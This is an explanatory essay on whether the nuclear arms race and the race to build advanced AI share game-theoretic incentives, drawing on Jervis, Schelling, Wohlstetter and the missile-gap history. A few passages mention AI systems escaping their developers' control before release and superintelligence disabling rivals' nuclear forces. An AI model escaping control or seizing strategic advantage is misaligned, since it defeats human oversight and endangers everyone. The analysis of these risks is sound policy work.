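# Do arms races and the race to build advanced AI share the same incentives?

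## What does it mean for two races to have the same incentives?

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up weapons, each largely in response to the other. The best-known cases are the battleship building of Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. In an AI capability race, rival firms or states each try to build more capable general-purpose AI before the others do. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all human work, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. Governments and companies often describe the AI race as an arms race, and many conclude that slowing down is too risky for anyone in it.

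That conclusion already shapes policy. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the military to integrate AI into many of its systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the order as one of several cases in which officials cite the race as a reason to accept danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

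### What the two words cover

Scholars have often defined arms races by what states do. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the US National War College, adopted the political scientist Samuel Huntington's definition, in which two states or coalitions keep increasing their armaments in peacetime, in competition with each other, because their purposes conflict or because each fears the other. Jennings also required armaments to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, with a matching rise on the other side. On the overall indicators, Jennings found an intense race between the superpowers from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968.

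A test like this can establish that a race is under way, but not why. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. Both governments could keep building ships even if neither wanted war.

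Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race because AI, unlike a warhead, has uses across the whole economy. Many of them prefer "technology race", while agreeing that it could contain an arms race in military AI. But classifying AI competition as an arms race would not be enough to identify its incentives because, as George Downs points out in the reference entry *Arms Race*, different patterns of incentives drove different historical arms races, and no single strategy works against all of them.

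### Payoffs and best replies

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, so it can describe these incentives mathematically. Suppose two states can each choose to hold back or race. There are four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, or either one races alone. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one state. Both states' payoffs across the four outcomes make up the incentive structure. This structure determines each state's best reply, which is the choice that serves it best given what the other does.

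Officials reasoned along these lines before the theory existed. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two lines would cancel each other out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. He concluded in favor of building the railway.

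Nicholson's comparisons leave out the fourth outcome, in which neither country builds, and Jervis remarks that the omission strongly biased the analysis. It also means we can't tell which game the two countries were playing. The comparisons show that Britain should build if Russia does, but not what Britain should do if Russia doesn't, because that depends on whether Britain would rather have the only railway or no railways at all. Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that an America behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere", which Arbel and Tokson also quote, similarly leaves out how good or bad it would be for both countries to go slower.

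The comparison of the two races uses four games throughout. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, tells the stories that three of them are named after.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

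In the stag hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody wants to leave while the others stay, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by leaving too. Some writers call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, so if one driver will not swerve, the other does best to swerve.

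In the harmony game, each side does best by cooperating, even if the other does not. Oye's example is the economist who believes that open trade is best for a country whatever other countries do. Two governments that believed this would both keep their markets open without a treaty.

| Game | One party's ranking, best outcome first | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
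| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone; both restrain; both race; restrain alone | race | race |
| Stag hunt | both restrain; race alone; both race; restrain alone | restrain | race |
| Chicken | race alone; both restrain; restrain alone; both race | race | restrain |
| Harmony (typical ranking) | both restrain; restrain alone; race alone; both race | restrain | restrain |

The rankings for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of their top two entries. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has no reason to stop even if it fully believes its rival's promise to stop, because that promise gives it the chance to race alone. An agreement therefore needs either penalties or many future rounds in which each side can retaliate for a betrayal, and future rounds don't help if the winner of this one can end the contest. In a stag hunt, a believable promise is enough, because the only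 reason to race is the fear that the other side will.

In a fifth possibility, which Oye calls deadlock, at least one party prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the two have no bargain to find. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. The warning also applies to AI, because two rivals racing at full speed might be in a prisoner's dilemma, a failed stag hunt, or a deadlock, and the three look the same from outside.

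### Building a bomb and using one

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes two small games about nuclear weapons. In the first, two states each choose whether to build them. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that has the weapons while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. A sole builder therefore ends up with +1 and its rival with −2. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up with −1. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

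| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A builds** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building. If B builds, A loses 2 by refraining and only 1 by building. So A builds either way, B does the same for the same reason, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the bombs are worth more to a sole owner than they cost. If they cost 3 and a sole owner could still extract only 2, building would leave a state worse off whatever its rival did, and the game would be harmony.

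In the second game, both states have bombs and must choose whether to use them. Each has a second strike, meaning it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Striking first weakens the enemy's retaliation but doesn't prevent it. If one state strikes while the other holds back, the attacker gets −2 from the weakened retaliation and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4.

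| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does best to refrain if B refrains, since 0 beats −2, and to strike if B strikes, since −4 beats −5. This is a stag hunt, so peace holds as long as each side is confident enough that the other will refrain.

The payoffs determine how confident A must be that B will refrain. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will strike. A loses an average of 5*p* by refraining and 2(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 2 + 2*p*, by striking. Refraining is better as long as *p* is below two thirds, so A can refrain even if it thinks B is somewhat more likely than not to strike. But if the loss from being caught unprepared were 20 instead of 5, the threshold would drop to one ninth, and a modest fear of attack would make striking the better choice. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters.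 One who will starve without a meal today is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts the others. The size of the payoffs therefore matters a lot in a stag hunt between parties unsure of each other. Oye holds that, in theory, only the ranking of outcomes matters in a game played once, which is right for a prisoner's dilemma but not for this kind of stag hunt.

The post adds that the game of use would become harmony if a first strike could not weaken retaliation at all, though no real second-strike force is that secure.

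So the same two states, with the same weapon, can face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to build it and a stag hunt when they decide whether to fire it. Decades without nuclear war are therefore poor evidence that the superpowers could have agreed never to build nuclear weapons, and the build-up is poor evidence that war was coming. The numbers are invented, and the post's premise that a classic arms race is a prisoner's dilemma is disputable. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, treated it as one of four possibilities, alongside chicken, deadlock and the stag hunt.

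Building and using may be much harder to separate with AI than with nuclear weapons. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the post quotes in order to rebut, argues that a state can own nuclear weapons and leave them in their silos, whereas for those who fear losing control of AI, making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash infers that nothing like nuclear deterrence can hold an AI race back. His premise seems partly right. A developer can train a system and decline to release it, but a system capable of escaping control could do its damage before any release. His inference is weaker, because a single choice to build and use AI could have the payoffs of the game of building, the game of use, or neither. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the payoffs depend on how likely the builder is to lose control.

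### Racing, and having reason to race

People may race even when racing doesn't serve their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace gives the example of a room full of chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. If they came for the prizes, they are making a mistake by playing chess. Similarly, many people are trying to build AI very fast, but that alone doesn't mean speed is their best selfish strategy.

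Grace insists on this because people use the race to justify two things, and both justifications require racing to be in the racers' interest. The first is moving fast even when that greatly harms or endangers others. A company that says it must risk other people's lives to win has no excuse if winning is not worth having. The second is giving up on coordination. Giving up on talks makes sense if a rival's payoffs make racing its best choice whatever anyone else does, but much less sense if the rival is racing by mistake or only because it expects everyone else to race.

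The conduct of companies and governments is some evidence of which choices serve their interests, since with this much at stake they presumably know what those interests are. But conduct alone can't show whether a party is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A party in a stag hunt is right to race if it expects its rival to race, and would be right to stop if that expectation changed.

Whether racing is "in their interest" also depends on who "they" are. Writing in *Time* in 2023, Grace noted that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise distinguishes the view that a nation should race for its own gain from the moral view that it should race because its victory would be much better for the world. The comparison of the two races concerns the builder's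 own gain or loss. Showing that the builder gains from racing would not show that it may impose the risk on everyone else, though showing that it doesn't gain would remove self-interest as an excuse.

### Who thinks the races are alike

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case that the two races are alike. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. He expects any arms control agreement during a tight race to be extremely unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would. The historian Niall Ferguson also draws the nuclear parallel. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and one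 between the United States and China. He calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War, so accepting the analogy does not by itself mean favoring a faster race.

Formal treatments also disagree. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation serves both states better. Grace argues that the AI race is not clearly an arms race in the sense that matters, and Arbel and Tokson argue that it is not a race at all.

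### Four things to compare

Most of this disagreement comes down to four features of a race, each of which moves the numbers in the tables above.

One is the prize for being first, which in the game of building was the payoff of 2 that a sole owner could get. Aschenbrenner expects the AI prize to be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. He compares a lead of one to three years to the technological edge with which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no finish line and that its secrets leak. Four months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival built on the same approach. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing the race is far less frightening if AI confers no decisive advantage.

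The threat of retaliation turned the decision to use nuclear weapons from a temptation into a stag hunt. The parallel with AI fails here by Aschenbrenner's own argument, because he predicts that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since many of China's nuclear systems are not networked. They add that a state that saw such a weapon coming might attack before its rival could finish it.

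The incentives also depend on who bears the harm, because a danger gives a builder a selfish reason to stop only if it harms the builder. Suppose that in the game of building, both sides lose a further 2 whenever anyone builds. A sole builder now gets −1, its rival gets −4, and each gets −3 if both build. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If each side's bombs inflicted the extra loss only on the other side, building would still be the best reply to whatever the other side did.

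The last feature is the value of one more step. The tables show a single choice, to build or refrain, but real racers choose repeatedly whether to add another warhead or train a more capable model, and the value of doing so can change. A state with no bombs may gain a great deal from its first few and almost nothing from its ten-thousandth. A more capable AI model may earn its developer more money, bring the developer closer to losing control, or both. A company that had good reason to start can therefore have good reason to stop before its rivals do.

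## Why did states race to build the bomb, and what did retaliation change?

The advantage of being first was largest at the start of the nuclear race, when nobody could retaliate. Physicists began warning governments in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Between those dates, a state that got the bomb first could use it without fearing a nuclear reply. That freedom gradually disappeared as both superpowers built the means to retaliate.

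Officials who compare AI to the atomic bomb are often thinking of the race to build the first one. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### Racing a rival that had stopped

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists abroad, many of them refugees from the Nazis, worried that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

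The fear that drove the Allies to build the bomb had the same structure as the game of building. If only one side had the bomb, it could destroy the other's cities without facing similar retaliation. If both had it, each could at least retaliate. Building was therefore the Allies' best choice whatever Germany did. The more destructive the bomb looked, the stronger the reason to hurry, because whoever came second would suffer the destruction.

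Early in 1942, German army officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up on a large weapons program. German physicists continued modest reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In terms of the game of building, the officials had judged that the bomb's benefits would not justify the resources it required.

The Americans had no good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then they had been racing an imagined rival for more than two years. Their 1942 decision to race was still not a mistake, because with so much to lose, even a small chance of a German monopoly was worth guarding against.

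The Americans' incentives are clearer from what they did once Germany was no longer a rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon.

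By the spring of 1945, fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason to build one, but the Americans carried on because the bomb was also worth having against enemies who lacked it. It might end the war in the Pacific without an invasion and give Washington more leverage over Moscow afterward. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by racing even if its rival holds back, but it doesn't prove that the Americans faced one. They may also have continued because the government had already spent most of the money, so finishing would cost relatively little, and because people rarely reconsider a goal when they have worked toward it for years and are close to reaching it.

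The American monopoly on the bomb then gave the Soviet Union the same motive the Americans had when they feared a German monopoly, which never came about. Stalin ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years later, well before American intelligence expected.

The United States did not exploit its head start as fully as the potential gains might suggest. In mid-1947 it had only about a dozen bombs. *Rivals, but No "Race"*, by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), notes that American spending on strategic forces was surprisingly low in the late 1940s, when Washington was supposedly practicing "atomic diplomacy". The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union while it could do so without fear of nuclear retaliation. A dozen bombs could not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, and a government may have many reasons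 besides fear of retaliation not to start a war.

### How retaliation turns an attack into a loss

Bernard Brodie, one of the first scholars of nuclear strategy, was thinking about the end of the American nuclear monopoly within months of Hiroshima. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he argued that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to avert them. He thought the first step was to ensure that the United States could retaliate if attacked.

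Suppose a state would gain 1 by attacking a rival that doesn't retaliate, lose *X* if the rival does, and gain nothing by leaving the rival alone. Let *r* be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation. The expected value of attacking is then (1 − *r*) − *rX*. If *r* is zero, this equals 1, so attacking is better than leaving the rival alone. The value falls as *r* rises, and attacking becomes the worse choice once *r* exceeds 1/(1 + *X*).

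In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) derives this threshold for threats in general. The threshold falls as *X* grows. If retaliation would do 9 times as much harm to the attacker as the gain it hoped for, any chance of retaliation above one in ten is enough to deter it. If the harm would be 99 times the gain, any chance above one in a hundred is enough. So greater destructive power, which had been a reason to hurry when only one side would suffer it, became a reason for restraint once the attacker would suffer it too. But *X* matters only if *r* is above zero, because an attacker sure of escaping retaliation has no reason to care how severe it would be.

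Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each side can count on a devastating second strike. Jervis pointed out that this has the same effect as an overwhelming advantage for defense, even though neither side can protect its cities. Attack makes no sense because the attacker will be destroyed in turn. MAD also eases the security dilemma, since a state can make its own retaliatory force safer without endangering its rival's.

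The chance of retaliation depends on whether enough of the victim's weapons survive and get through, and whether the victim's government would fire them. Wohlstetter became famous for his work on survival, and Schelling for his work on credibility.

### Why survival matters more than numbers

In the 1950s many people assumed that retaliation was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be madness.

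Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside a bomb's crater, one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the huge attack aimed at it. By the formula above, a one-in-a-million chance of retaliation deters only an attacker that would lose about a million times what it stood to gain.

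On this view, a force deters attack if it can strike second, and such a force may look quite different from one that is good at striking first. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles it must clear. The country must be able to afford the force and run it safely in peacetime. The weapons must survive an attack, and the leaders must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. Finally, the bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

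A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. If each weapon had a 70 percent chance at each of the five hurdles that follow an attack, about 17 in every 100 would succeed. If the chance of surviving the attack fell to 10 percent and the rest stayed the same, the number would fall to between 2 and 3. The country would need seven times as many weapons to make up the difference, and even that might not be enough, because the same bombs would destroy extra bombers parked at the same bases. Wohlstetter noted that building another base costs far more than delivering one more weapon against it.

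Submarines and silos changed these odds because an attacker can't aim at a submarine it can't find, and a missile in a hardened underground silo can survive anything but a very near miss. Wohlstetter later described American strategic forces in the mid-1950s as sitting at a few unprotected points with too little warning of an attack. Soviet forces were even more vulnerable and stayed that way until the mid-1960s. In 1958 Wohlstetter warned against expecting miracles from the new Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles, but by 1974 he credited submarines and silos with making the balance more stable.

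### The fear of being struck first

When forces are vulnerable, even a state that would much rather have peace is again tempted to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of attack could increase the other's until one of them attacked. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

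The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* gives two countries these payoffs:

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, like the game of use. Schelling then adds a chance that each side will attack even though it shouldn't, perhaps because its leaders are irrational, someone launches by mistake, or the other side has misjudged what those leaders want.

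If that chance is 20 percent for B, A averages 0.7 by refraining (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −0.5) and 0.4 by attacking (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0), so A refrains. If the chance is 80 percent, A averages −0.2 by refraining and 0.1 by attacking, so A attacks. B can work this out, so it attacks too.

More generally, let *h* be both what a country gains by a surprise attack and what it loses by suffering one. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side will attack is below 1 − *h*. In the table, *h* is 0.5, so restraint is better if that chance is below one half. Vulnerable weapons raise *h* because whoever strikes first can destroy them and escape most of the retaliation. If *h* is 0.9, a chance of more than one in ten is enough to make each side attack. If *h* rises above 1, a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

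Schelling was surprised to find that fear doesn't spiral in this model. If both sides know the basic risks and calculate correctly, fearing each other's fear doesn't make them more likely to attack. If the risk is high enough to make one side attack, both do; otherwise neither does. The spiral appears only when fear itself makes people more likely to shoot. The householder's nervousness alarms the burglar, whose alarm makes the householder more nervous. Governments in a crisis probably act on both calculation and nerves, which is one more reason to want weapons they can safely wait to use.

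The model also implies that a country can gain by making its rival safer. If its ability to launch a surprise attack makes the rival nervous, it should visibly reduce that ability, or even pay to improve the rival's warning system. Schelling compares the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault; if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

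### A threat that leaves something to chance

Secure second-strike forces also make some nuclear threats hard to believe. A government might well retaliate after an attack on its own cities, but it might not start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country because Soviet troops had crossed a border in Europe. Threatening to do so would not deter an invasion if nobody believed the threat.

Schelling argued that a government can threaten a risk of disaster when it can't credibly threaten the disaster itself. If one person in a rowboat says to another, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has good reason to row. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and it works because the person making the threat only partly controls the outcome.

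Schelling saw limited war the same way. A few American divisions might not have been able to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but by fighting they would have created a real danger of nuclear war through panic, a false alarm, or a misread move. He likened them to a series of tripwires, each attached to a device that might go off. The threshold of 1/(1 + *X*) shows why this danger can be enough to deter an invasion: when the possible loss is enormous, even a small chance of it outweighs most of what an invader could hope to win.

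A crisis of this kind is a game of Chicken, because both sides run the risk of war and each wants the other to back down first. Schelling warned that a government that provokes a crisis and avoids war has learned little about how dangerous the crisis was, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a deliberate attack is irrational. Their destructiveness also lets governments coerce each other, but only if an accidental war remains possible.

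### The missile gap

Both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons even after they could retaliate. A second-strike force is never finished, because the other side can always improve its accuracy, its numbers, or its defenses. Neither superpower could see clearly what the other was doing, so even a government that would have been content with a secure retaliatory force had to guess how large an attack that force might need to survive.

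The best-known case is the American guesses about Soviet missiles around 1960. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the country had organized mass production of ICBMs. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares the projections that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that analysts later established.

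| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Projection of the intelligence community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and awkward, and wait for a better model. The analysts knew little except that the Soviets kept testing the missile, and they assumed it would be widely deployed. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading missile analysts, estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. The Air Force concluded that the evidence existed and that the agencies were failing to collect it.

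Caution explains some of this, but so does self-interest. The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and observe that the footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services.

There was still a respectable argument for preparing for the worst. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", recalled that the American strategic forces of the late 1950s presented no more than about 50 targets and had no warning system against missiles. About 150 Soviet ICBMs might have destroyed them. By Alsop's count, some 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three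 of ten chambers loaded. He mistook the share of analysts who were worried for the probability that they were right. But he was right that, with bombers that vulnerable, even a fairly small chance of a large Soviet force was serious.

Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, settled the question. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department later published. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The same document describes the Soviet launch complexes as highly vulnerable, with unprotected pads in pairs only three or four nautical miles apart. Americans had feared a disarming first strike for three years, but by 1961 the Soviet Union had much better grounds to fear one.

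Khrushchev's bluff was an inexpensive way to make the Soviet Union look too strong to attack, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, expanded the Minuteman and Polaris programs after becoming president. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

### Were the superpowers reacting to each other?

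Many writers concluded from this episode that each side in an arms race overestimates the other and builds for the worst case, which gives the other a reason to do the same. If they were right, much of the nuclear build-up came from misunderstanding, and better information or mutual restraint could have ended it.

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested the claim that the US overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviets deployed. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only 2 cases, and the top of the range in only 9. For ICBMs, the actual increase beyond what was already built or under construction averaged three times the middle of the predicted range. During the missile gap, he argued, American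 analysts did overestimate Soviet ICBMs, but they underestimated the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much.

He also questioned the logic, because a government that expects a large enemy program may decide that answering it is hopeless. Robert McNamara, as defense secretary, argued against a heavy missile defense of American cities because the Soviets could build enough missiles to overwhelm it. A government may also see a chance to get ahead cheaply if it expects its rival to do nothing.

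In his second article, Wohlstetter argued that it was absurd to speak of a race when the United States and the Soviet Union were moving in different directions. Adjusted for inflation, the US budget for strategic forces fell from peaks of more than $19 billion a year between 1956 and 1961 to less than $7 billion in 1974, while Soviet spending rose steadily. The total explosive power of US strategic weapons had once been two and a half times its 1972 level.

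In one of several replies in *Foreign Policy*, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that counting missiles and bombers was selective. The United States had overestimated how soon the Soviets would have accurate missiles with multiple warheads and how widely they would deploy missile defenses, and American officials had used those overestimates to justify new weapons. Halperin and Stone added that the perceived threat depended on more than secret estimates, since officials could make a small danger look large by choosing what to disclose.

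Paul Nitze, a veteran defense official broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, gave the clearest example of the two sides reacting to each other. He recalled that American analysts in the early 1960s expected the Soviets to deploy some 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. Partly for that reason, the United States put multiple warheads on its Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. The Soviets ended up with fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze thought this was partly because the new American warheads would have made the interceptors useless.

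Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, rejected the premise that being ahead mattered. He compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill", copying each other's weapons without getting anywhere, and proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programs and continue the pause if Moscow did the same. His grandson recounts the argument in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019).

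Wohlstetter's figures rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which every increase on one side brings an equal or larger one on the other, but they don't show that the rivals ignored each other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but noted that each superpower followed the other's weapons programs with almost desperate attention. Underestimates also stopped being the norm. By the mid-1970s some American intelligence projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads within a decade, and officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed.

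The Soviets kept building while American budgets fell, but this does not show that Warnke's plan would have failed. The Soviets had started far behind, and in the mid-1970s the United States still had more strategic warheads overall and forces better able to survive an attack. A state in the Soviet position would have built up whether it wanted to secure its own second strike or take away its rival's. A state trying to secure its own might have accepted Warnke's offer once it had caught up, while one trying to take away its rival's would have used the pause to get ahead.

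## Does an extra weapon help the state that builds it?

A state that wants only to retaliate gains little from more warheads once it has enough. A state that wants to destroy its rival's forces can't know how many warheads it needs until it knows how many the rival has. So whether a state gains from an extra missile, or from continuing to race, depends on what it wants the weapons for.

### How much is enough?

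In a November 1962 memorandum, Defense Secretary McNamara told President Kennedy that nobody could say precisely how large a retaliatory force had to be. He suggested that the ability to kill about 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy more than two thirds of Soviet industry would be enough to deter a deliberate attack. He called this ability "assured destruction". Once the United States had it, further offensive weapons would have to be justified by their ability to limit damage to America.

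*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, reprints McNamara's estimates. The figures below assume that the Soviet public had little protection against fallout.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% |
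| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry. Going from 400 to 800 would raise that share by only three percentage points. The number of people killed per warhead would also fall, from about 250,000 for each of the first hundred to 65,000 for each one between 400 and 800 and 30,000 for each one after that. An attacker would hit the biggest cities first, and McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads it would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

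Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, published a similar table in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, they estimated that a retaliatory strike with 100 one-megaton equivalents would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The book's own table gives 30 and 76 percent for 400, and 39 and 77 percent for 800. By then officials had settled on a standard of killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying half of industry, so somewhere between 200 and 400 delivered warheads would be enough.

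The United States had far more. In his 1967 speech on *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would be sufficient if delivered. Much of the difference was there to make up for weapons that would be destroyed in an attack or fail to get through. If only 17 in every 100 survived and got through, as in the earlier example of the five hurdles, 2,200 weapons would deliver about 370.

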